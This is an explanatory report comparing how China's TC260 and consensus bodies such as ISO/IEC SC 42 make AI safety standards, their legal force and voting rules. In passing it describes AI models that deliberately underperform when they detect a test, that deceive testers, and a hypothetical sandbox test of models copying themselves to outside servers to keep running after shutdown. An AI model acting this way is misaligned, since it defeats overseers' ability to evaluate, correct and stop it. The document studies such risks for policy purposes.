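# State-directed AI safety standards in China's TC260 compared with industry and consensus standards bodies

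## What TC260, the consensus bodies and catastrophic-risk lines are

AI safety standards are technical documents that set out how developers should test, control and document AI systems. In China, most of them come from TC260, a national committee that works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Elsewhere, they come mainly from international bodies whose members must agree on a text, and from developers' own associations and published policies. Comparing these arrangements raises the question of whether a state committee or a body that works by agreement among experts and firms should decide when an AI system is too dangerous to build or release.

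According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), researchers at the American developer Anthropic had warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework ("the Framework") on 14 September 2026, the day that article appeared, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) records. The Framework is non-binding guidance.

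### Standards, laws and consensus

A technical standard is a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out a common way to make, do or measure something. It may give the dimensions of a plug or the procedure for testing a chatbot before launch. Unlike a law, which officials or courts can enforce with penalties, a standard creates no duty by itself. It becomes binding through something else, such as a law that refers to it, a contract, or, in China, official status as a mandatory national standard. Most Chinese standards lack that status, but Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, recommends that companies use them as a reference point for meeting the law.

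Standards often supply the detail for aims set in law. In April 2026 Chinese regulators issued interim measures on AI services that imitate human personality. TC260 is preparing an accompanying standard with basic and enhanced levels of requirements for data security, content and risk management. The standard is to be mandatory, according to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report from SESEC, a project through which European institutions follow Chinese standards work.

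The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, IEC, use "consensus" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. They mean general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important group with an interest in the standard keeps opposing it on a substantial issue. A consensus body is an organisation that needs this kind of agreement before it publishes. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also calls the making of the first Framework "consensus-driven", because TC260 gathered input from across the AI community. That is closer to consultation. Consensus in the ISO sense requires more than listening to people's views, because it gives a determined objector some power to hold up the text.

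### The organisations

TC260 was founded on 15 April 2002, according to the *Cyber Policy Portal Database* of UNIDIR, a United Nations research institute. It was first called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. Its current English name, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, appears on the cover of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), but some English texts kept the old name, as SESEC (2024) did in December 2024. The committee formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards body. It takes much of its direction from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI and is also the country's main office for online censorship. SESEC puts TC260 under the joint leadership of the CAC, SAC and the industry ministry, while Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China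 Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place it "under the CAC". The two accounts are compatible if one distinguishes the body the committee formally belongs to from those who direct it. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

By April 2026, TC260 had published more than 400 national standards on subjects such as cryptography, identity checks and cloud computing, but it gave AI its own working group, WG9, only that spring. WG9's chairman is Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of government-linked Chinese institutions, describes him as a prominent Chinese voice on severe AI risks, including loss of control. His appointment puts someone who takes these risks seriously in charge of the agenda, though it does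 not commit the group to any particular limit.

The nearest international equivalent is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint information-technology committee. According to ISO, it was created in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. SC 42 writes its own standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that work on products containing AI.

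The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which individual engineers or companies, rather than national delegations, write and vote on standards. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is an association for developers of the most capable models. It publishes reports on good practice, which are not formal standards. Several of its members also publish their own safety frameworks, which are policies naming the capabilities that would make the company add safeguards or halt.

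### Who directs and who can block

SAC, the Chinese agency to which TC260 belongs, also has a seat in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, so the contrast is not simply between a Chinese state and a Western market. ISO's members are national standards bodies, and an early SC 42 membership list has 22 participating members and 14 observers, with SAC for China beside ANSI for the United States. SAC also has a separate committee for general AI standards, TC28/SC42, which has worked on a Chinese adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) shows that SC 42's parent committee scheduled its November 2025 plenary for Chengdu.

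People and public money link Chinese and international standards work. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* describes a TC260 meeting where more than 30 experts from ISO/IEC committees, including Germans, Americans and Britons, joined over 900 Chinese participants. SESEC also reported that in August 2025 TC260 announced ISO/IEC 27553-2:2025, an international security standard whose drafting China had led. The Shenzhen government's *2025年度深圳标准领域专项资金拟资助奖励非合同类项目清单*, a list of planned subsidies, includes 172,179 yuan for a Lenovo company's part in IEEE 3168-2024, a method for testing the robustness of language services that use machine learning.

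Companies take part in TC260. Sheehan and Singer point out that the acknowledgments of the 2025 Framework include Alibaba and Huawei. On 20 March 2026 the committee publicly invited organisations to join its AI group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*. By April WG9 had 89 members, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens. Li Tieyan, who spoke at that spring's plenary, was both Huawei's chief AI security expert and vice chair of a European standards group on securing AI.

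The two kinds of body differ in who directs the work and who can block a result. A project now under way in WG9 illustrates the difference. The CAC proposed a mandatory standard for the security of AI agents, programs that use tools and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, leads the drafting. SESEC reports a debate over the proposal: the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature, and some stakeholders feared that premature binding rules would hinder innovation. Objectors can argue for a different text, but they face a regulator that proposed the project and also supplies the committee's chairman. The CAC was also prominent at the first meeting of an earlier TC260 committee, where a CAC vice minister presided and the agency's head gave a keynote speech, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*.

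No government holds that position in SC 42, where a draft fails if too many national bodies vote against it, so a minority of countries can stop a limit that most of the others want. In the Frontier Model Forum, the firms that might obstruct a limit are the ones it would restrain. State direction also has a weakness, because a regulator that can impose a strict line over industry's objections can also abandon it when its priorities change.

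### Loss of control, thresholds and red lines

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A system that obeys only nine out of ten shutdown commands is therefore not under control. In misuse, the system follows instructions from someone who wants to do harm, for example by building a weapon. The distinction affects what a standard should require, because checks on customers may reduce misuse but do little about a model that resists its developer's control.

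A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer's obligations change. Once a model reaches it, the developer might have to go beyond ordinary testing and guard the model's files more closely or delay release. A red line is a prohibition on an act or outcome, whatever the benefits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries proposed as a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Thresholds and red lines are often used together, because a developer needs an earlier measurement to warn that a model is approaching the forbidden outcome. Catastrophic-risk line is a broader term for any stated limit at which a developer must stop, restrict or add protection because very large harm is possible.

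Translation complicates all of this because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually keep the two apart, using safety for accidents and unintended behaviour and security for protection against attackers. The same two characters appear twice on the cover of Framework 3.0, translated as "Safety" in the document's English title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The *anquan* risks in Framework 3.0 include both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips.

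"Controllable" is ambiguous too. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Matt Sheehan's finding that the Communist Party's calls for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Framework 3.0 still pairs "safe" with "controllable" in its guiding principles, but TC260 also writes there that AI must always remain under human control, which is much closer to the meaning of loss of control given above. "Red line" can also mislead. In 2024 the AI Safety Benchmark from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, had a category called "bottom lines and red lines" that covered politically sensitive and illegal content. Chinese specialists also call that subject content security, meaning the requirement that AI output contain nothing illegal or politically prohibited. Counting every *anquan* rule as a safeguard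 against catastrophe would therefore overrate the Chinese documents, though dismissing them all as censorship would overlook the passages on human control.

### A four-part test for a working line

Many documents express concern about catastrophe, but far fewer specify when a developer should stop. A catastrophic-risk line can do that only if it specifies a harm, a measurable trigger, a test method and a required response. A line with all four can still be set much too high or not be binding on anyone.

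A hypothetical limit might prohibit the release of any model that completes at least 60 per cent of a set of self-copying tasks in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model from reaching outside machines. The tasks might include renting a server, moving the model's own files to it, starting the copy and keeping it running after someone deletes the original.

The harm is that a model able to copy itself to machines its developer does not control may keep running after the developer switches it off. The trigger is measurable, since the model crosses the line once it completes 12 of 20 tasks.

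The 60 per cent threshold means little until the test method is specified. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of completing each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 40 per cent, below the threshold. If testers allow three independent attempts per task and count any success, its expected score rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. The number of tasks also matters, because chance affects a short test more. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent will complete at least 12 out of 20 tasks about one time in four, but it will reach 60 per cent on 200 tasks in well under one run in a hundred. A usable method therefore has to state the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It also has to account for models that deliberately underperform. TC260 notes in Framework 3.0 that, by industry accounts, some models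 have done this when they detected a test.

The invented limit does include a required response, "must not be released", but it is poorly suited to the harm. A self-copying model is dangerous as soon as it runs with network access, and developers use new models internally before they sell them, which a ban on release would not prevent. A better response would start with the developer cutting the model off from outside networks as soon as it crosses the line, and keeping it cut off until a new test shows that added safeguards work.

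## What force a TC260 document has

A limit that passes the four-part test still restrains developers only if someone can penalise them for ignoring it. TC260's texts range from planning papers to standards that a product must meet to be sold legally. They are easy to confuse because even some of the weaker ones use "shall" throughout. The code on the cover and the name of the issuing body are better guides to a text's force than its wording.

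### From planning papers to binding rules

Research reports and planning papers have the least force. In January 2025 TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)", which Sheehan and Singer describe as a map of the current and future standards that would put the first Framework into practice. The draft sets no requirements that a company could violate. The Framework goes further by recommending measures against particular risks, but it carries no penalty either.

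TC260 also issues practice guides, whose codes contain the letters PG. Its secretariat organises and publishes these as "standards-related technical documents", according to the foreword of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南—个人信息跨境处理活动认证技术规范* (2022), a draft guide on certifying transfers of personal information abroad. A September 2025 practice guide on AI emergencies sorts incidents into four levels of severity and sets out how a company should prepare for, contain and report them. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes the guide as requiring companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. However, a practice guide cannot create that duty by itself, so a regulator could punish a company for not reporting an incident only if a law or regulation already required the report.

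Some documents in TC260's own series lack the letters PG but rank no higher than those that have them. One is TC260-003, a "technical document" on generative AI, published in English translation as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). Another is TC260-005, on the ethics of AI applications, which creates no new rules according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). In an official interpretation, TC260 (2026) listed human control among the minimum requirements of TC260-005 and said regulators may use the text as a reference, but a company that disregards it breaks no rule.

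The state issues national standards, which carry the code GB, from the Chinese *guobiao*. The suffix "/T" marks a recommended standard (*tuijian*). The main AI example is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's (SAMR) *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which covers the same subject as TC260-003. TC260 hosts the text on its website, but the cover carries the names of SAMR and the standards agency SAC. Under the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), the state only encourages companies to adopt recommended standards. A company can still bind itself, because it must announce which standards it follows and bears civil liability if its products or services fall short of them.

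A standard without the "/T" is mandatory. GB 45438-2025 prescribes how providers label AI-generated content, using both notices that people can see or hear and identifying data inside the file. A companion regulation from the CAC and three other departments determines who must label the content. Article 25 of the Standardization Law bans making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. A company that breaks this ban faces civil claims, penalties under product-quality and consumer law, an entry in its credit record and, if the conduct amounts to a crime, prosecution. A subject can also move from guidance to a mandatory standard, as labelling did. TC260 first covered it in a 2023 practice guide, which gave regulators a chance to see how companies coped before the state made labelling compulsory.

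Regulations from the CAC and other departments outrank all of these texts, and laws from the National People's Congress outrank the regulations. The most important regulation for chatbots is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which provides for penalties against companies that do not comply.

| Type of text | AI example | Issuer | Who faces legal consequences for ignoring it |
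|---|---|---|---|
| Research report or planning paper | Draft AI Safety Standards System (2025) | TC260 | Nobody |
| Framework | Framework 3.0 (2026) | TC260 | Nobody |
| Practice guide or technical document | Guide on AI emergency response (2025) | TC260 | Nobody directly |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI services | SAMR and SAC | A company that has announced that it follows the standard |
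| Mandatory standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025 on labelling | SAMR and SAC | Any company whose product or service fails the standard |
| Regulation | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | The CAC with other departments | Providers of the services that the regulation covers |

### How a national standard is made

The Standardization Law divides the work among SAC, the government departments and the technical committees. The detailed steps are in SAMR's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the regulation on managing national standards.

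Anyone, including a company or a private citizen, may propose a standard. For a mandatory standard, only a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, can turn the proposal into a formal application. For a recommended standard, TC260 prepares the application, and a department or industry association reviews it before it goes to SAC. Both applications must include a draft text, so whoever writes the draft has early influence over what the standard will cover.

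SAC then has a specialist body assess the project and invites public comments on it, normally for at least 30 days. The assessors consider, among other things, whether the industry is ready for the standard and how it compares with foreign ones. SAC issues a plan if it approves the project and has to give reasons if it refuses.

A drafting group then writes the draft standard and an explanatory note. Its members must have relevant expertise and represent a broad range of interests. The note covers any tests the group ran, the expected economic effects and how the group settled major disagreements, so readers can check it for signs that objectors weakened a limit during drafting. Both documents go out for public comment, normally for at least 60 days, and China also notifies the World Trade Organization if the standard is to be mandatory.

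After the drafters address the comments, the technical committee reviews the text at a meeting, under voting rules set by a separate regulation. In a field without a committee, at least 15 experts review it instead. They try to agree by discussion, and if they can't, three-quarters of them must vote for the draft for it to pass. A draft that does not pass goes back for changes, and the project may end if the parties cannot reconcile their views.

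A reviewed draft still needs approval. The committee sends it to the responsible department or an industry association, which checks it and forwards it to SAC. SAC has specialists examine both the text and the procedure, including how serious disagreements were handled. SAC approves recommended standards itself, but mandatory ones need approval from the State Council or a body the State Council has authorised. The standard is then published and takes effect after a transition period.

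The CAC can intervene at several of these points. It can apply to start a mandatory standard, as it did with the project on AI agents, and then run the drafting, consultation and review itself, or entrust the drafting and review to TC260. It can also steer recommended standards, because a department normally has to review TC260's applications and final drafts before they go to SAC. The Communist Party has also given policy directions through the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is in practice the same organisation as the CAC under another name. The office's *Several Opinions on Strengthening National Network Security Standardization* (2016) set out these directions in 19 articles.

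Stopping a standard is even easier. Only the CAC or another department can apply for a mandatory standard, so one can't go ahead if none of them applies. A recommended standard may stall if the reviewing department declines to forward it.

But the CAC cannot issue a national standard alone. SAC can reject the project at the outset or end it later, and other departments can object. When departments disagree, SAC mediates, and if that fails, the dispute goes to a State Council coordinating body. To put a strict limit on dangerous models into a national standard, the CAC would therefore have to persuade other parts of the government, including the industry ministry, but it would not need the developers' consent.

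A practice guide avoids most of this process. TC260's secretariat can publish one when it chooses, without project approval from SAC or final sign-off from SAC or the State Council. It may still consult, as it did when it circulated the 2022 guide on personal information as a draft for comment. The tradeoff is that a practice guide cannot ban anything. But it can still matter to companies, because the 2022 draft was meant to give certification bodies the criteria for certifying them under Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law. A company that ignored such a guide would break no rule, but it would have trouble getting the certificate.

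### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory

In the textbook account, a standard gains legal force when a law cites it. *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws* (Xi and Liu, 2026) examines how Chinese cybersecurity law does this. A keyword search of China's national standards database found 1,488 standards on network and information security, of which only five, including GB 45438-2025, were mandatory. The Cybersecurity Law refers to standards in three articles, each time to the "mandatory requirements" of national standards, so it gives no legal force to the other 1,483.

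The count of five is probably a little low if security standards are defined more broadly. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) includes GB 46864-2025, a mandatory standard on wiping information from electronic products, which a search for "network security" or "information security" would probably miss. This does not change the main finding that Chinese law rarely gives recommended security standards force by citing them.

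Xi and Liu also found clauses with the opposite problem, such as Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law. It requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, but Xi and Liu found no suitable standard for most of these products and services, which leaves little to enforce. The mandatory standard on AI agents could fill part of this gap if regulators treat agents as network products or services.

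Generative AI standards instead get most of their force from a compulsory filing procedure. The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing from anyone who offers the public a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", official terms for services that could influence what people think or do together. The April 2023 draft, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have made every company submit an assessment to the CAC before offering generative AI to the public. The final rules do not explicitly say that the assessment must come first, but officials still treat the procedure as a condition of launch. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, calls it a filing for "going online".

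A company in China that has trained its own chatbot and wants to open it to the public must file both its algorithm and its model. The algorithm filing comes from older rules for certain algorithm-based services, which the Interim Measures extend to generative AI. A company that connects its chatbot to a model another firm has already filed can simply register the service. TC260-003 requires companies that build on someone else's model to use one that has been filed.

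The company then carries out the assessment itself or hires an outside agency to do it, as TC260-003 allows either. The assessors go through every provision on training data, the model and safety measures, and mark each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". They also sample the training data and the chatbot's answers and check them against a list of 31 risks. If the company does the work in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety assessment and the legal review must sign the report, so that senior people answer for the results.

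A company that fails a provision can still pursue its application by showing that another measure achieves the same effect or by explaining how it plans to comply. The report must then conclude that the company meets the requirements only "partially". TC260-003 does not specify which overall result a company needs for its filing to succeed, so the regulator has to decide.

The company submits its file to the provincial internet office, which passes it to the national CAC. If the filing succeeds, the CAC publishes the filing number on its website. If the company launches without filing, regulators can penalise it under the Interim Measures. The offence would be failing to assess and file. TC260-003 would formally remain a technical document, though that makes little difference to a company that wants a filing number.

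Companies face pressure only over the parts of TC260-003 that the assessment covers. Chapter 4 tells providers to pay close attention to AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8. A company can therefore complete it without producing any evidence about loss of control.

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and gave these requirements the status of a national standard, but it formally weakened the test method. In TC260-003, the list of risks is "normative", meaning it is part of the requirements, and the assessment procedure has its own chapter. In the national standard, both are in "informative" annexes, which offer guidance but impose no requirements. Companies may hardly notice the change if the officials who handle filings continue to ask for the same tests.

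It is less certain how far companies follow the standard after launch. The American research centre CSET, in an introduction to its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, called it unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry and how quickly companies replace their models. Filing gives officials the most leverage before a launch, when the company needs something from them. Afterwards they have to find violations themselves or rely on complaints and the company's own reports.

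Developers that hope to sell to the state also have a commercial reason to comply with recommended standards. The regulation on national standards encourages their use in government purchasing, infrastructure and basic public services, but each agency decides whether to require a given standard.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the status of the Framework

A high-ranking legal text can also impose no obligations on developers. In October 2025 China added an article on AI, Article 20, to its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. It also promotes the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

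According to AI Safety in China, Article 20 signals policy priorities and creates no new binding obligations for developers. That reading fits the article's wording, which describes what the state will do, and its place in a chapter on "support and promotion". It is hard to see how a company could violate Article 20, whereas it can violate GB 45438-2025 by leaving off a label. Officials may still find the article useful to cite when they propose new AI safety standards.

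Regulators can still use the non-binding Framework. Two days after the release of version 3.0, Chinese media carried an interview from the state television programme *News 1+1* with Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. In the transcript, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen agrees that the Framework is not mandatory but calls it a measuring stick that regulators can use when supervising companies. He adds that companies that follow it voluntarily will earn more consumer trust.

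Wen is a legal scholar, not a regulator, and he cited no case in which officials had used the Framework this way. His argument is still plausible, because many legal duties are vague, and an official deciding whether a company's precautions were adequate may well consult guidance that the CAC helped to shape. A company might therefore change its behaviour because of the Framework without ever having broken it. Any penalty would still need a basis in a law or regulation.

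The Framework is guidance, though it is often misreported as a regulation. The television interviewer came close to this error by introducing the text as guidance but then saying that version 3.0 specified prohibited acts and drew "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models. Prohibitions in a guidance document have no legal force until a binding text adopts them. Version 2.0, for example, recommended "circuit breakers" that could halt an AI system in an extreme situation, but no regulator could have fined a developer for lacking one based on that recommendation alone.

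The Framework is still likely to influence regulation. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk guidance of NIST, the American standards institute, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster. They cite the labelling rules and TC260's call for organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading AI risks, which it issued ten days after publishing version 2.0. A recommendation in the Framework is therefore best read as a candidate for a future standard, and its legal force will depend on whether that standard is a GB/T or a GB and on which regulations refer to it.

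## How consensus bodies agree a standard

Chinese officials can start, approve or stop a mandatory standard without the consent of the developers it would bind. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, by contrast, a text needs the support of national standards bodies at several points. The rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, which ISO/IEC (2026) have rewritten as one common procedure. The new edition replaces the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1 and applies from 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

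Each country has one vote in SC 42, however large its AI industry. A national body can join the committee as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which receives the documents and may comment. Every national body may vote on the last two drafts of a standard, even if it has not joined the committee.

### From proposal to publication

A project begins with a proposal, which can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee or an outside organisation in close liaison with the committee, although liaison organisations have no vote. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the proposal. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of the supporters must also nominate experts to do the work. A vote against counts only if the national body explains it, but the secretariat may not judge whether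 the explanation is good.

A working group then writes the working draft. National bodies appoint most of its experts, who act in a personal capacity. Once the group reaches consensus, the text goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, and national bodies send comments. The committee must respond to every comment, and it keeps revising the draft until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus or the committee gives up. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it. The chair may skip the committee draft stage when the experts already agree.

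The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies for a vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that lack technical comments. A national body that would accept the draft only if the committee changed the text must vote no and say what is wrong.

If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it, usually as a final draft, and national bodies vote again under the same two conditions, with no further changes to the technical content allowed. If the final draft passes, ISO and IEC correct any remaining errors and publish the standard. Unlike a Chinese mandatory standard, it needs no government approval after the experts have finished.

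### How eight members can defeat twenty-two

Suppose that SC 42 had 30 P-members and voted on an enquiry draft containing the invented limit described earlier, a ban on releasing any model that completes at least 60 per cent of a set of self-copying tasks. Twenty-two members vote for the draft and eight vote against it, each with technical comments. The 73 per cent support among P-members is enough, but the draft fails because 27 per cent of the votes are against it, which is too many.

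The table gives this result and some variations on it. The last two rows add votes from 20 national bodies that are not P-members.

| P-members for and against | Other national bodies for and against | Support among P-members | Share of all votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–8 | None voting | 73% | 27% | Fails |
| 23–7 | None voting | 77% | 23% | Passes |
| 14–6, with 10 abstaining | None voting | 70% | 30% | Fails |
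| 19–11 | 20–0 | 63% | 22% | Fails |
| 24–6 | 12–8 | 80% | 28% | Fails |

When only P-members vote, the limit of one-quarter against is the stricter condition, so a draft in effect needs 75 per cent support. Abstentions make blocking easier. If ten members abstain, six others are enough to block a draft. The two-thirds condition matters when many other national bodies vote, because their support can reduce the share of votes against but cannot secure approval for a text that more than a third of the P-members oppose.

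The 75 per cent figure is close to the Chinese rule for fields without a technical committee, where three-quarters of an expert panel must support a draft if discussion fails. But China chooses its panel within one country, while the members of SC 42 answer to industries and governments with competing interests.

Starting a project is also easier than finishing one. Twenty of the 30 members could approve the proposal even if the other ten objected, but the enquiry draft would fail if those ten voted against it. Supporters of a strict limit therefore have good reason to soften it long before the formal vote.

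A defeated majority can still turn the text into a Technical Specification, which needs only two-thirds of the P-members voting, so the 22 supporters would be enough. For an urgent market need, a simple majority can publish a Publicly Available Specification, which lasts at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Both types of document may contain requirements, but neither is an International Standard, which has special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. ISO/IEC also allow competing specifications on the same subject, so one group of countries could publish a limit of 40 per cent and another a limit of 80 per cent.

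### Consensus in practice

Most of the bargaining happens before the formal votes, while the chair still has to decide whether the committee has reached consensus. ISO's definition of consensus requires the absence of "sustained opposition" from any important group on a substantial issue, but not unanimity. The committee must also try to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

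An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone raises it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with the committee's consensus. The committee's leaders decide case by case whose interests are concerned. If they find that an objection does not meet these criteria, they record it and continue. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they can proceed even if they fail. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though the objectors may appeal.

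An expert from a single AI company who opposed the 60 per cent limit would probably not hold up the draft for long. Opposition from developers in several countries would be harder to set aside, because the limit would restrain them. The chair could still declare consensus and send the draft out for a vote, but would have little reason to if they expected eight countries to vote against it. Objectors therefore have more influence than the definition of consensus alone suggests.

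### Why the result tends to be a procedure

Members find it hard to agree on numerical limits in such a system because they can oppose the same number for different reasons. Of the eight objectors in the example, three might want a limit of 40 per cent, three might want 80, and two might distrust the test. Moving the limit in either direction would win some over but could lose some of the original supporters. If the draft instead required each developer to set and document its own limit, all eight could vote for it without changing their minds about the right number.

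SC 42's best-known standard takes this approach. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. National bodies voted on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and the standard came out in December.

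ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Its main clauses cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. The organisation must assess and treat risks, assess the effects of its systems on individuals and societies, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists controls, which are measures for changing a risk, but an organisation may leave out those it does not need if it justifies the omission.

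The planning clause requires the organisation to "establish and maintain AI risk criteria" that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it does not supply the criteria. One developer could decide to withhold any model that completes 10 per cent of the self-copying tasks, while another could tolerate anything below 90 per cent. Both could meet this requirement if they documented their criteria and used them in their assessments.

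ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it as *Information technology* (2024). It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, a risk management standard for every kind of organisation, and adds advice on AI where SC 42 thought it necessary. For some principles, including the one on adapting risk management to the organisation, SC 42 added nothing. The guidance has three main parts, which cover principles, the organisational framework, and the process of assessing and treating risks. Annexes list common objectives and sources of risk and relate risk management to the life cycle of an AI system.

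According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an organisation setting its risk criteria under ISO/IEC 23894 should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, determine the level of risk, keep measurements consistent, and handle several risks that occur together or in sequence. These are sensible questions for a developer worried about loss of control, but the standard leaves the developer to answer them.

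*AI Risk Management*, a draft standard from European standards bodies, similarly requires providers of AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the acceptable levels. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The need for broad agreement is probably only part of the explanation. ISO's management standards, whether for quality, information security or AI, share a common structure and much of their wording, and they have to suit small firms as well as large developers. Once SC 42 had chosen to write a management standard, a limit on self-copying would have been out of place. Risk criteria also usually depend on what a system is for. ISO/IEC require an organisation to determine its risks according to a system's intended use and field of application, but a general-purpose model has no single use.

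Standards in some other fields set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite aviation, where the accepted limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can estimate such rates from aviation's long records of accidents and component failures. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control, so even a committee that wanted a numerical limit would struggle to defend one.

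A procedural standard can still improve a developer's decisions. Ziosi and colleagues compared risk management standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that the companies named specific thresholds but often failed to justify them. The standards put more weight on justifying risk criteria and on linking test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that followed both would have to explain why it chose a particular threshold, although it could still set the threshold too high.

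### Two routes without national delegations

Engineers or companies vote directly in IEEE, so a developer does not first have to persuade its country's standards body. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation comparing approaches to AI governance, describes IEEE's standards as practical guidance that works across jurisdictions.

Member developers of the Frontier Model Forum agree on its reports among themselves, without a public vote, before the Forum publishes them. They can therefore write about the most capable models without first satisfying countries that do not build them. But outsiders cannot tell from a report whether any company resisted stricter wording, or which one did. In ISO, by contrast, all national bodies receive the result of the enquiry vote, the comments and the secretariat's observations on each comment.

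### What gives these documents force

None of these bodies can fine a company for ignoring its documents. Their force comes from four other sources:

- **Contracts:** A customer can require its AI supplier to follow a standard. A supplier that agrees and then fails to do so has broken the contract.
- **Procurement:** A government or large company can accept bids only from suppliers that meet a standard. This matters to developers that want the business and has little effect on those that do not.
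- **Certification:** An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a certified organisation must have a documented process for assessing the likelihood and impact of AI risks and comparing them with its risk criteria. Since the organisation sets those criteria, a certificate does not show that its limits are strict. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance and no requirements to certify against.
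- **Reference in law:** A legislature or regulator can cite a standard and so make it part of a legal duty. ISO/IEC reminded national bodies of this possibility on the cover of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

Official adoption alone does not make a standard compulsory. In March 2026 CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changes. Its members then had until September to give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Companies in those countries may still ignore it unless a law, contract or buyer requires it.

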